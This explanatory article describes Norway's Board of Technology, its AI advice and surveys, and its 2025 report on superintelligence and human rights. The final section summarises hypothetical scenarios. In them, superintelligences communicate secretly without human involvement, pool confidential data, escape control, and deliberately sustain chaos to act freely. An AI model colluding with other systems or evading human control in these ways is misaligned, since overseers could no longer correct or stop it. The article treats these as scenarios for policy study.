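# The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) on artificial intelligence and public debate

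## What the Board is, how it works, and what Norwegians think of AI

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) is a public body in Oslo that advises Norway's parliament, the Storting, and other authorities on new technology. It carries out technology assessment, which is the study of how a technology may affect society, to inform political decisions. It must also stimulate public debate about technology. The name covers both the Board's 15 appointed members and its secretariat of eight. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Board has spent much of its time on artificial intelligence. It has advised politicians on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request) and published a report on superintelligence and human rights in 2025. In 2026, one critic called for the Board to be closed over its report on data centres.

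### Mandate, members and money

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, initiated the Board in 1999, and a royal resolution of 17 November 2000 fixed its statutes, according to the Board's annual report for 2024 (Teknologirådet, 2025). The State Administration Database's *Teknologirådet* entry dates the first appointments to 30 April 1999. *Der norwegische Teknologirådet* (2013), a profile by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, reports that the Storting wanted something like the Danish Board of Technology and that members of parliament cannot sit on the Norwegian board. Tore Tennøe, the director since 2001, added a Dutch influence in an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners* (2021), saying that the Danes were doing inspiring things with citizens and the Dutch had an edge in analysis.

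The Board's statutes require it to further technological development that is good for people and the environment, take a position on the challenges and opportunities of new technology in every area of society, promote public debate, and propose measures. The Board chooses its own questions and methods. It can start a report without a commission, and ministries have no formal way to stop one.

The government appoints members for four years, with one reappointment possible, and chooses them for personal competence while also considering gender, geography and age. The Board that served until November 2024 included people from universities and research institutes, the roads administration, the consumer goods group Orkla and a doctor's office in the south-west. The current Board serves from 1 January 2025 to the end of 2028. Seven members stayed on, eight are new, and Sverre Gotaas, who came to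 the Board from the industrial park at Herøya, remains chair. The new members include Siri Bromander, who heads research and development at the security company mnemonic and has a doctorate in cyber threat intelligence. The members normally meet five times a year to set the strategy and choose projects, which the secretariat then runs.

In 2024 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries gave the Board 13.0 million kroner, over 99 percent of its income. The Board spent 14.9 million, about two thirds of it on staff, and its reserves fell from 2.1 million to 0.3 million. The Board attributed the drop mainly to office maintenance and its year chairing EPTA, the network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. The grant for 2025 was 13.3 million, according to mnemonic. The government picks the members, a ministry supplies nearly all the money, and the Research Council of Norway supervises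 the administration. The Board's independence is protected by the wording of its statutes, which also give it its own secretariat and rules of procedure.

### How a project runs

Many of the Board's projects start on a list of trends. The staff follow developments abroad all year, and each New Year the Board presents a handful of them to politicians in *Tech Trends for the Storting* (*Teknotrender for Stortinget*). A trend becomes a project only if it meets a current need in society, involves technology as an important part, fits the Board's strategy, and lets the Board contribute something that others would not.

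The five trends for 2024 illustrate how strictly the Board selects its projects. AI in election campaigns became a project with a short report and a workshop for citizens. Climate technology led to a report on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, remained a possible project for 2025. The Board put self-driving cars under observation. It dropped the new weight-loss drugs because they fell outside its strategy, even though it had just told the Storting that they could change public health policy.

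For many projects, the Board then appoints an expert group, which usually includes at least one Board member. The group helps finalize the project's design, weigh opportunities and problems, and develop proposals. The expert group on generative AI, for example, included a philosopher and a data manager from the labour and welfare administration.

The Board consults stakeholders and lay people at different stages of its projects. In a project on cell-based agriculture (meat, milk and eggs without animals), the secretariat first scanned for signals in areas from animal welfare to trade and sorted them into six trends. It then presented these to the farmers' union, the dairy company Tine and others so that they could challenge them. For carbon removal, it held an evening meeting with citizens in November 2023 and printed their assessments beside its own account of ten methods. Involving lay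 people is partly a legal obligation, since the Board's statutes call for emphasis on methods that bring lay judgement directly into the assessment. The Board's *About us* page lists citizens' panels, consensus conferences, scenario workshops and open hearings among its methods.

The Board normally launches a finished report at an open meeting, often online, with politicians on the panel, and staff then give talks about it. In 2024 they gave 86 talks, to audiences ranging from the Ministry of Finance to pensioners of the aluminium company Hydro. Tennøe told the Rathenau Instituut that advice should specify who needs to do what and who should take the lead. The director's slogan is "don't be boring", and Tennøe described the Board's reports as a gift that the receiver did not know they wanted. The comparison suits a body that sets its own agenda, but it also suggests that a report might be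 unwelcome because its recipients did not ask for it.

It is harder to establish whether any of this changes policy. Teknologirådet judged in a self-assessment that it had met its goals for 2024, but most of the evidence was counts of activity, such as eight publications, 13 meetings and 26 newsletters. It was more careful about effects, noting that political decisions always have many sources.

The Board has also tried AI in its own work. In *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026), it documented 35 cases of using AI in technology assessment, including mapping experts and stakeholders, writing scenarios and running "virtual expert groups".

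### The Technology Group and the strategy on AI

The Board's most regular route into parliament is the Technology Group (Stortingets teknogruppe). Members of the Storting with an interest in technology founded it in 2014 because new technology often shaped their politics but was discussed too late. The group is open to all parties, and the steering committee elected in 2021 had members from six, ranging from the Socialist Left to the Progress Party. As the group's permanent secretariat, the Board suggests topics and arranges the meetings, which are either closed and held at the Storting or open and online. Of the four meetings in 2024, one presented the year's tech trends and three dealt with AI, covering copyright, the EU's AI Act, and digital influence on elections.

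The Norwegian Board of Technology proposes topics and also supplies much of the briefing, so it has considerable influence over what interested politicians hear about first. For instance, its *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025) gave the Storting an early warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at a human level. The first item was AI that can reason, plan and act, and the Board concluded that AGI "may be just a few years away". Another item covered technology companies' growing demand for electricity. The 2026 edition was framed around the rivalry between the great powers and picked five trends that the Storting could act on that year.

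The strategy for 2024–2027 has two priorities. One is technology policy within the limits of nature, which covers energy, climate and the use of land and resources. The other is "democratic artificial intelligence", and here the Board gave itself four roles:

- a radar for regulation and new policy
- a driving force for AI that is useful to society
- an arena for addressing the risks of AI
- a "democracy lab" for AI

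The radar role is close to what the Board already did for the Technology Group. The next two roles conflict somewhat, because the same eight people are to push for more use of AI and host the debate about its dangers. Both fit the Board's statutes, which mention opportunities and challenges, but it helps to check which role the Board was playing in any one report. The democracy lab is the newest idea of the four. Over the strategy period, the Board wants to involve lay people and people affected by AI, and to try out new ways of doing so.

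### The citizen workshop on public services

The lab began with a panel of 29 citizens and two workshops in the autumn of 2024. The September workshop was about AI in election campaigns, and the one on 28 November was about AI in public services. The Board published the results of the second workshop in 2025 as *Citizen Workshop: Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (*Innbyggerverksted: Kunstig intelligens i offentlige tjenester*).

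According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, 26 randomly selected citizens took part. The starting point was that people meet public services at certain moments in life, such as having a child, needing help with mental health or looking for work, and that AI may come to play a large part in those moments. The staff wrote three stories about services that do not yet exist: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and an AI system that predicts which young people will need help so that the authorities can step in early. The participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and every participant filled in a questionnaire.

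The Board found that the participants were fundamentally positive about AI. They gave the authorities eight pieces of advice, most of them conditions for using it. The participants accepted AI as a way to simplify services and as a supplement to professionals, but they wanted strong data security and privacy, and equal access for everyone. They also wanted municipalities to work together on shared solutions, and the authorities to start where mistakes have small consequences and use any resources AI frees up to improve services.

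They came closest to a refusal when they said that AI cannot always replace human professionals and that the authorities should be cautious with predictive analytics. Both positions are mild, since the first still allows for replacement in some cases and the second is much weaker than a ban, even though it concerns a system that would single out young people before anything has happened.

One limit of these discussions is that the Board had a large influence on what people talked about, since it wrote the stories and its staff led the groups. Another is that the stories were hypothetical, and it is easier to view an AI psychologist favourably when nobody has had to use it. But the participants considered specific services and had time to hear each other's objections, which most people don't get to do when they answer a question about AI.

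### What the surveys show

The broadest survey of Norwegian attitudes to AI dates from March 2025, when the polling company Norstat questioned a nationally representative sample for Consumption Research Norway (SIFO), an institute at the university OsloMet. The survey was part of RELINK, a research project that included the Board. In OsloMet's *An out-of-control race* (2025), the researcher in charge, Dag Slettemeås, reported that about eight in ten respondents were concerned about disinformation, surveillance, fraud, election manipulation, hacking and identity theft. Eight in ten also feared that AI would produce content so realistic that people could not tell real from fake. Among women, 82 percent worried about AI-made impersonations of ordinary people, which are often sexual.

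Survey respondents had little trust in the technology companies and only slightly more in the authorities. Only 17 percent believed the companies' promises that superintelligence would benefit science, health and the climate, while 38 percent were sceptical and nearly half had not made up their minds. One in three (43 percent of men and 25 percent of women) had great confidence in the government's strategy to make Norway the world's most digitalised country by 2030. Only one in four trusted the authorities to ensure that AI would benefit the whole population, but a large majority still wanted them to regulate it. These views are compatible if people doubt that the state will succeed but see nobody else who could.

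The SIFO (2025) report is more measured than OsloMet's headline about it, which focused on fear. The report described a certain ambivalence, in which people see the potential of particular AI solutions but dread fast, uncontrolled development. This helps explain why the workshop sounded much more positive than the survey. The Board had asked about particular services from public bodies, while much of the survey concerned the technology race as a whole and the companies that run it.

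A larger and slightly newer survey, *Innbyggerundersøkelsen 2026* (2025), covers AI in the public sector. About 16,000 people answered questions on life in Norway for this Citizen Survey, which DFØ, the state's agency for public management, carried out in September and October 2025. Six in ten were worried about privacy when public bodies adopt AI, and opinion was divided on whether it would reduce costs. Seven in ten were satisfied with public services, so the worry did not reflect general discontent with the state, but trust in the public administration had fallen to 51 percent. Compared with SIFO's one in four, that figure suggests that many Norwegians who trust their authorities in general do not extend that trust to AI, though the questions differed and the surveys were half a year apart.

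Figures on use are scarcer and come from consultancies that sell advice on AI. In KPMG's *AI-undersøkelsen 2025* (2025), 12 percent of people in work said they used generative AI on the job to a large extent. That figure excludes occasional users, so it doesn't show how many Norwegians have tried it. Ramboll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026) found that three in ten public and private organisations did not use AI at all. It also found that Norwegians' trust in AI was still rather low, especially in public services, which is consistent with DFØ's result.

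Both large surveys predate the events of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. On 10 November 2026, the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad invited its readers to answer a questionnaire in *Er du bekymret for hvor KI er på vei?* ("Are you worried about where AI is heading?"). The introduction mentioned job losses, scientific breakthroughs and recent expert warnings that humanity could lose control of AI. Anyone could reply, so the answers will come from readers who cared enough to fill in the form, after being reminded of reasons to worry. They cannot replace a new representative survey.

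The workshop has a sampling problem too, because 26 people are too few to show what share of Norwegians would accept an AI psychologist, or whether men and women differ on this. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about plus or minus 19 points, against less than one point for a sample of 16,000. Surveys can measure such shares and differences, and if they repeat their questions they can also track changes over time.

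Surveys are much weaker at showing the reasons for people's views and the conditions they attach to them. When nearly half of a sample has no view on the companies' promises, a survey can only record that, while a workshop gives people information and a chance to form a view. The two kinds of evidence agree on privacy, for example, which came first on the participants' list of advice and worries a majority in DFØ's survey. DFØ's respondents were split on whether AI would save the public sector any money, while the 26 workshop participants also considered who should get the savings.

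## Advice on generative AI in work, public services, schools and elections

The Board's most comprehensive advice on AI is the report *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway* (*Generativ kunstig intelligens i Norge*). The Board began the work in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, by inviting seven people with varied expertise to form a group. It launched the report on 30 May 2024 at an open online meeting with a state secretary from the digitalisation ministry, three members of the Storting and two of the experts.

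In its English summary, the Norwegian Board of Technology describes generative AI as increasingly powerful and versatile, but also harder to understand and control. Earlier information technology mainly affected manual and rule-based work, whereas generative AI affects knowledge workers and creative professions. It can replace some jobs, but it can also complement employees' knowledge. The Board thought the effects on working life could be large but found them hard to measure. Developing the models takes so many resources that the largest technology companies hold most of the knowledge and can define how the technology works. Generative AI has also made it much easier to produce convincing fake sound, images and video, which can be used for fraud, abuse and disinformation.

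The Board considered the EU's AI Act a solid foundation on which Norway could build its own policies, if it acted quickly. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of EU law through the European Economic Area. The expert group proposed twelve measures under three headings: useful innovation and use, AI infrastructure in Norway, and digital resilience.

### The twelve measures and what became of them

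The measures on innovation and use start with enforcement. Because AI is used in every sector and no single regulator knows them all, the Board wanted the existing regulators to enforce the AI Act in their own fields, with one strong coordinator with the expertise and equipment to help them. The Board was advising on how to organise supervision that the government already planned. In a letter of January 2024, which the Storting published with a committee recommendation, the digitalisation minister Karianne Tung wrote that the government was working to put a national supervisory apparatus in place.

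The other two measures under this heading were for public bodies that want to use generative AI but don't know how, or whether they may. The AI Act requires regulatory sandboxes, in which organisations can try out AI systems with guidance from the authorities. The Board proposed a new one under the Directorate for Digitalisation (Digdir), with a wider mandate as an "AI incubator" for the public administration. It also proposed a "problem-solver" network, under the forum where agency leaders coordinate digital services, so that each agency would not have to settle the same doubts alone. On a Digdir podcast, a guest whose council advises public bodies said that many of them wondered how generative AI could help with the changes they faced, and admitted that the council did not have many answers either.

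Since then, the government has launched KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a national arena for advice on using AI responsibly. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge* ("This is how KI Norge will be"), Tung presented it with its director, Hans Christian Holte, a former head of the labour and welfare administration, NAV. Tung said it was for organisations that did not know whether they were allowed to use AI or where to begin, or could not afford consultants. KI Norge is close to the incubator the Board had asked for, but it also serves private companies, while the incubator was meant for the public administration. It is unclear whether the Board's advice led to KI Norge, because the AI Act requires sandboxes in any case, and six Conservative members of the Storting had proposed them in 2023, before the Board's report came out.

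The four infrastructure measures build on one another. Language models need large amounts of good Norwegian data to work well in Norwegian, and committee members from three parties had pointed out that the models used in Norway were trained mainly on English text, with its cultural assumptions. The Board wanted the National Library to make Norwegian data available, with restricted access and payment to rights holders. Because training and running models takes computing power, it asked for more powerful supercomputers in Norway as a national infrastructure investment. The Board also proposed that the state offer Norwegian language models as a shared national service, and that a research institution develop quality criteria because there would soon be many models to choose from. A headline on the IT news site Digi summed up part of this as a wish for a "Stat GPT", a GPT run by the state.

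Government policy has moved in the same direction. One goal of the government's *Veikart for det Teknologibaserte næringslivet* ("Roadmap for technology-based business") is to enable innovation through KI Norge, access to supercomputing and language models developed in Norway. This commits the government to less than the Board proposed, since companies can have access to Norwegian models without the state running them as a public service. The digitalisation ministry also commissioned a survey of who develops and uses language models in the country, *Fra ord til økosystem* ("From words to ecosystem"), which consultants delivered in September 2025.

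The remaining five measures concern digital resilience:

- guidelines for openness about AI-generated content and for labelling it
- cross-party rules for generative AI in election campaigns, in time for the 2025 parliamentary election
- more fact-checking, either by strengthening the non-profit Faktisk.no or by setting up an independent national centre for verifying sources
- a "psychological defence", meaning a national function that detects foreign disinformation campaigns and advises on them
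- stronger efforts on AI security, with a formal national capacity to analyse threats and develop risk scenarios

Under the last of these measures, the Board also said that Norway should develop its own positions on the global governance of AI and secure a seat in the EU's new governance bodies. The follow-up has been slow. More than two years after the Board had asked for such work, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* ("Norway wants to contribute to AI control"), on 12 October 2026, that the government was working on a new strategy for AI safety, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Labelling was again already on the government's agenda, since Tung had promised to follow up on it in a letter of January 2024.

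### Cited more clearly than adopted

The Board has good evidence that people in government know the report. It lists references to the report in the government's digitalisation strategy (*Nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi 2024–2030*), a Research Council report on supercomputing, the Directorate of Health's overview of AI terms and the government's web page of AI resources. Using AI's possibilities is one of the strategy's priority areas, but the government was working on the strategy before the Board had published anything on the twelve measures. In March 2024, Labour and Centre Party members of the Storting's local government committee, whose parties were then in government, cited that work as a reason to reject other people's AI proposals.

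The Storting's AI debate was about those twenty proposals, which six Conservatives had put forward on matters from cooperation between regulators to guidelines for schools. The debate was scheduled for 15 March 2024, eleven weeks before the Board launched its report, so it cannot have drawn on the finished advice.

The Board came up in committee when members debated whether Norway needed another body like it. The Conservatives wanted an independent AI council, modelled on the country's Biotechnology Council, to raise ethical debates, advise on responsible use and possibly, in time, supervise algorithms. They had set aside 10 million kroner for it in their alternative budget, compared with the Board's grant of 13 million. The members from the Socialist Left and the Red Party said a new council was unnecessary because the Board already did a good job of explaining important issues and keeping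 the Storting informed. The committee's majority, which included the Socialist Left but not the Red Party, advised the Storting to reject all twenty proposals.

Members of the same two parties later cited the report in a Storting committee recommendation from the 2024–25 session, on how fast AI was developing and how it challenged society and democracy. They also warned that AI could concentrate power. So the report has served as a reference for politicians, at least on the left, and much of what the Board recommended has become policy in some form. But there is no case where the government clearly did something because the Board had proposed it. The Board's advice overlaps so much with EU requirements and other people's proposals that such a case would be hard to find even if the Board had been influential.

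### Productivity in public services

The public sector had made little progress with AI when the Board gave its advice. In *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), the National Audit Office of Norway reported that more than half of the agencies it investigated had no experience with AI. Ellen Strålberg of the Board said in the Digdir podcast that the auditors had approached about 200 state bodies. The Audit Office called the digitalisation ministry's efforts unsatisfactory and its coordination weak. Its recommendations were much the same as the Board's: better infrastructure, shared solutions, access to good data and a common interpretation of the law.

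Use has probably grown since. Ramboll put non-users at three in ten for 2026, much lower than the Auditor General's "more than half", though Ramboll also counted private organisations and the Auditor General looked only at central government.

Tennøe explained why this matters in *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor* ("Generative AI and the public sector"), a set of slides based on the report. The number of people over 80 will double by 2040. As a result, according to the government's long-term outlook, which a finance ministry official presented to the Board in September 2024, there will be more care work but no more people of working age to do it. If that is right, public services must get more done per employee or offer less. Tennøe suggested that generative AI could write reports and minutes, help with casework and let staff search an archive by asking questions. It could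 also support decisions so that more people could make expert assessments, and nurses could take on some of the work doctors do now.

Tennøe put the gain at 155,000 full-time equivalents in the public sector, but the figure is shaky. The National Audit Office of Norway, which had also used the figure, revised the footnote on it in October 2025 to describe the method in simpler terms and clarify how uncertain the result is.

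Tennøe had three reservations about using AI in this way:

- **Reliability.** The models hallucinate, meaning that they make things up, and have no grasp of what is true. They can be unpredictable and may have goals and values that differ from ours.
- **Bias.** The models learn from historical data, which may lead them to discriminate, and the data are not Norwegian.
- **Explainability.** A public body should be able to give reasons for a decision, but nobody fully understands how the models work, and OpenAI keeps the details of its own models closed.

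Tennøe's answer was to embrace the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as welfare, education, justice and migration, including human oversight, logging and an assessment of possible harm. Employees should remain "the human in the loop" and contribute critical thinking, ethics and responsibility. Citizens in the Board's workshop on public services later took a similar view, accepting AI as a supplement to professionals.

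This answer is in some tension with the argument about ageing. Employees who have to check everything an AI system produces may lose much of the time it saves, but without checks the reservations apply in full. How much labour AI frees therefore depends on how reliable it is for each task. Tennøe recognised this and assigned the proposed problem-solver the question of when a chatbot at NAV is reliable enough.

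### The Board's test on itself

Tennøe's slides cited the consultancy BCG's claim that generative AI made work 25 percent faster and 40 percent better in quality. The Board then tried AI on its own work, which is largely reading, writing and talking to experts, and benefited less than that.

The Norwegian Board of Technology divided its work into three phases: spotting trends and designing projects, carrying the projects out, and communicating the results. Staff tried assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on specific tasks in each phase and logged what happened. The systematic testing ran from spring to autumn 2025, and by the end the Board had covered 35 tasks. It published the results in May 2026, about a year later than planned.

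In the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work*, project managers reported the effects of AI as they perceived them. They judged its contribution by time use and by three quality criteria for technology assessment: reliability, relevance and legitimacy. Legitimacy matters because the Board's advice carries weight only if politicians and the public accept how it was produced. One of the 35 cases, a "virtual expert group", might give sensible answers, but it is doubtful that a politician would accept it in place of the seven people behind the 2024 report.

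AI worked best for testing ideas early in a project and for well-defined tasks such as summarising, translating and taking meeting notes. The Board says in general terms that AI had less impact on productivity, relevance and overall quality than the staff had expected. It adds that this fits the wider research, which has so far documented only limited productivity gains.

The study is small, done in an office of eight, and its method is weak. The people who used the tools also rated them, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool has saved them. The tools were at least half a year old when the report came out, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The Board calls the findings preliminary. Still, few public bodies that recommend AI to others have tested it so openly on themselves, and a disappointing result is more credible from a body that has set out to promote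 useful AI.

### Schools

The Board has said little in writing about AI in schools, and its statements don't amount to a position on when pupils should use it. Its English publication list has no report devoted to the subject. In 2024, organisations asked the Board for talks on schools and education, among other topics. In January that year, the Board and the Norwegian Data Protection Authority had YouGov ask 1,009 adults about generative AI, and Teknologirådet's *Personvern og generativ KI* ("Privacy and generative AI") includes a question on whether offering pupils personalised AI assistants would be positive. Tennøe's slides list education among the high-risk areas that need strict requirements.

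Others have taken the lead on guidelines for AI in schools, which were one of the Conservatives' twenty proposals. Committee members from the Conservatives, the Socialist Left and the Red Party saw a need for them, citing teachers' reports of widespread cheating, but only the Conservatives and the Red Party backed the proposal. According to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* ("Clear message from the government"), the government has since asked the Directorate for Education to issue national recommendations. The recommendations warn particularly against AI in primary school, allow cautious use in lower secondary school, and have older pupils learn to use it for a purpose. A Conservative politician pointed out that the Conservatives had proposed the Storting decision the government was following up.

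### Elections

The Board has been much more active on elections. Half the world's population could vote in 2024, the first big election year after generative AI became cheap and easy to use. The Board followed the campaigns to draw lessons for Norway's own election in September 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence in the super election year of 2024* concluded that AI had not decided the outcomes, though its precise effect was hard to determine. It found no indications of a significant influence in the EU, India or Taiwan.

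The United States was a partial exception. The Board cited the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, for the view that AI-generated disinformation probably had a polarising effect there. The false claims mostly confirmed what people already thought and did not change how they voted. Asking only whether AI changed the election result would miss this harm. The Board also warned that the tools were developing fast, so a fairly calm 2024 did not guarantee that later elections would be calm.

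As chair of the EPTA network, the Board also initiated and coordinated the network's report *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). Nineteen member bodies in Europe, the United States and Japan each assessed AI in campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and the public sector, and the democratic control of AI. The Board wrote the Norwegian contribution and led the comparison with the other 18. On 21 October 2024 it presented the report at a conference in the Storting, where representatives of 27 parliaments met. About 100 people attended, including 41 parliamentarians.

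In Norway, the Board focused on the political parties. A law on campaign content would raise questions about free speech and take time to pass, while parties can agree on their own rules in a few months. The Board had already called for cross-party rules in its 2024 report. At the September 2024 workshop, citizens proposed ground rules for AI in the 2025 campaign, which the Board published in a separate report. It also raised the subject with the Technology Group and the ministries, and made the case in the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* under the headline "The parties should make rules for the AI election campaign" (*Partiene bør lage regler for KI-valgkampen*).

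It is unclear how far the parties followed the Norwegian Board of Technology's advice. The Board's overview of countermeasures lists Norway with Denmark, Switzerland and the EU as places that have rules for political parties' use of AI, but it does not name the Norwegian parties or describe their rules. The parties may have adopted separate guidelines rather than the common rules the Board had asked for. Common rules would have been more useful, since a party that refrains from using fake images gains little if its rivals keep using them.

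The Ministry of Local Government appointed its own Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, Democracy and Elections on 6 June 2024, a week after the Board's launch and too soon to have been a response to it. The group delivered *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025) in February 2025, seven months before the vote. Its task was broader than the Board's and also covered covert interference and the security of election administration. The group considered Norway well protected by its strong and diverse media, but sounded more worried than the Board about what had already happened. It saw AI as amplifying existing threats by spreading content faster and making influence operations more sophisticated, and cited the 2024 elections and Romania as examples.

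## The 2025 report on superintelligence and human rights

In 2025 the Norwegian Board of Technology also turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built yet. It warned the Storting about AGI in its trend report at the start of the year and followed this up with a project called "Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence". According to the Board's *Artificial intelligence* page, the project was to explore what AGI could mean for Norway, but the page lists no results from it. The closest thing to a result is *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (*Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter*), a December 2025 report that the Board wrote with Norway's national human rights institution, NIM (Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter). The two had published a joint report in each of the three previous years, so this one may be more a continuation of that series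 than a product of the AGI project.

Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) use "superintelligence" for machine intelligence above the human level, a step beyond AGI. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they say that a superintelligence could be much faster than people, consist of many systems working together, or simply be smarter. They expect it to act on its own, work in every field and improve itself. They leave out the question of machine consciousness, since a system could be superintelligent without being conscious. They note that no superintelligence exists today.

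### A third actor in human rights law

Human rights law is based on people holding rights and the state owing them duties. Some duties require the state to leave people alone, and others require it to provide services such as schooling or health care. States also write the conventions, enforce them at home and answer for breaches before bodies like the European Court of Human Rights. In a democracy, voters hold the state accountable for these responsibilities. Teknologirådet and NIM think this division of roles works well in Norway today.

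A superintelligence would be a new actor, neither state nor citizen, that states and citizens may be unable to control. Human rights conventions place no duties on such an actor. The two institutions conclude that the crucial question is who owns it and who can stop it, because this will determine who gains and who loses power.

The report's best evidence comes from technology already in use. In a 2022 case about air passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice noted that it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and that this could deprive the person of an effective legal remedy. People can't properly contest a decision if nobody can follow the reasons for it. A more capable system that made more of the decisions would extend this problem to health care, schools and the police.

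Superintelligence would weaken other rights too. People would have little privacy from a system that can infer their sexual orientation from their shopping and their mental health from how they type, and they might feel obliged to hand over more data in return for longer, healthier lives. Free speech is protected partly because it helps people search for truth. It would lose that part of its justification if people stopped searching, as they may if a machine always supplies the answer. Teknologirådet and NIM also ask whether a superintelligence should itself have free speech or a vote, but they don't try to answer.

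The argument about a third actor applies best where the superintelligence acts on its own. If a company or a state controls it, it is closer to a tool that makes its owner more powerful. Human rights lawyers have long dealt with powerful companies and overbearing states, and much of the report is therefore about an old problem on a far larger scale.

### Companies or states in control

The report contains four scenarios, each with a short story followed by a legal analysis. They differ in who controls the technology, but all of them rest on the same assumptions:

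- The year is 2030.
- AI has improved until it set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and this has produced superintelligence.
- The great powers are in a race, with the United States and China in the lead.
- Regulation has grown out of laws and institutions that already exist or are on the way.
- Norway plays some part in events.

Teknologirådet and NIM give no argument for the intelligence explosion. They chose 2030 because it is close enough to make political action seem urgent and far enough away for large advances. That is a sensible way to write a scenario, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence by then.

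In the company scenario, technology giants in the United States and China own the models, the data and the infrastructure. Norway buys access and is delighted at first, as case processing speeds up, healthcare queues shrink and municipalities use less energy. But when the authorities ask about errors, the companies reply that they deliver the technology "as is". Under trade pressure, the EU has dropped key rules for high-risk systems from its AI Act.

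The Norwegian state then has the human rights duties, but only the companies control the systems, and they have no direct duties under international law. People's protection against surveillance and discrimination depends on contract terms. They give up personal data to get better services. Companies develop medicine and education for those who can pay, and anyone without access to the best AI has almost no chance in the job market. Even politicians need the companies' systems to assess their own proposals.

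The legal reasoning here is a little hasty. Human rights law already obliges states to protect people against private companies, and the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The scenario is plausible only if Norway and the EU have become too dependent to enforce such rules. That could happen, but it would be a political failure that politicians still have time to avoid.

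Teknologirådet and NIM instead conclude that state control over superintelligence is essential. They argue that whoever controls the technology must be legally accountable.

In the next scenario, the state has that control. The great powers have taken over the most advanced systems, and Norway has used part of its oil fund to set up a national AI company. It gets models and hardware from leading technology companies in return for letting them use Norwegian data centres. By 2030 a Norwegian superintelligence helps the government with budgets, emergency planning, energy policy and welfare services. Norway has a new supervisory authority and an ethics council, but people find it harder and harder to overrule the system's recommendations.

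Social and economic rights improve in this scenario, as everyone gets better and cheaper health care and the benefits are spread more evenly than under the companies. Civil and political rights are weakened, because rivalry between states gives the government a reason to claim emergency powers and set rights aside. The government merges data from different parts of the public sector, watches people more closely and lets the police step in before a crome is committed. People start to avoid opinions that might look dangerous. The government and the civil service gain power at the expense of the Storting and the courts, which can no longer check them properly. The two institutions warn in the report that democracy would be in danger.

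In the state scenario, the Norwegian state is a legal person with human rights duties, as Teknologirådet and NIM required, but rights still suffer because nobody can enforce those duties. This scenario therefore doesn't support the conclusion of the company scenario. Together, the two scenarios support the narrower claim that whoever controls a superintelligence needs someone else with the knowledge and power to check them.

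"State control" has two meanings in the report. In the company scenario it means the state can regulate the technology, and in the state scenario it means the state owns and runs it. None of the four scenarios has private companies developing superintelligence under strict rules that independent courts can enforce, although that model is the closest to current European policy.

### Global control or none

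At the start of the global scenario, the great powers have blocked international rules so they can keep control of their own systems. Then American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their two superintelligences have begun to communicate without human involvement. Soon afterwards, both systems make identical scientific breakthroughs using confidential data from both countries. Frightened, the great powers agree to slow development, partly roll back the most advanced models and set up a World AI Control Panel. A "red line" protocol restricts actions the systems may take without human involvement, such as changing their own code or taking control of military forces.

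Norway appoints an AI ambassador, tries to mediate and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence" suited to Nordic societies. This is the best outcome for human rights, which in Norway remain much as they are today. People can complain and get compensation, independent courts can review decisions, and nobody is punished for a crime they have not yet committed. Results vary elsewhere, with authoritarian states insisting on weaker political rights and countries with a small public sector doing little for social rights.

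Global control may not explain much of this good outcome, since Norway does well largely because it already has strong courts and a welfare state. The scenario also requires the great powers to regain control of escaped systems, and Teknologirådet and NIM don't explain how. They add a global superintelligence with judicial powers to keep the others in check, but somebody would have to control that one too.

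In the last scenario, no one is in control. Open and leaked models have spread, and thousands of actors, from universities to criminal networks, run their own superintelligent agents. One open system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and others use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Some researchers claim that the systems deliberately maintain some chaos so that they can act freely. Norway still has laws and ethical guidelines, but the state cannot enforce them.

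In this scenario, every human right is under threat, because all of them depend on a state able to protect them. Teknologirådet and NIM compare the situation to the philosophers' "state of nature", in which power replaces law. Rich people buy private protection and leave everyone else unprotected. The world reaches this point step by step, because at each stage holding back seems to conflict with short-term security and economic interests. The argument about a third actor becomes fully relevant at this point, because superintelligence pursues interests that no state or company has chosen.

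The report gives surprisingly little attention to the right to life, the right most obviously at stake. Its chapter on rights covers democracy and the rule of law, social and economic rights, dignity and non-discrimination, privacy, and freedom of expression, but has no section on the right to life. Elsewhere the report devotes several pages to warnings that AI could kill everyone, but none of its scenarios ends that way.

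The conclusions are more careful than the company scenario. In its English summary, the Norwegian Board of Technology says that the scenarios do not point to a single correct answer. It asks for a responsible actor with legal obligations, and warns that companies could take power from states but also that state control could make the state too strong. It also calls for global cooperation, openness, a spread of power and enforced rules. These principles are reasonable, but the report would have been more useful if it had applied Tennøe's rule that advice should specify who needs to do what. It contains no measures, while the 2024 report on generative AI had twelve, many of them addressed to a particular body.

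### How likely is superintelligence?

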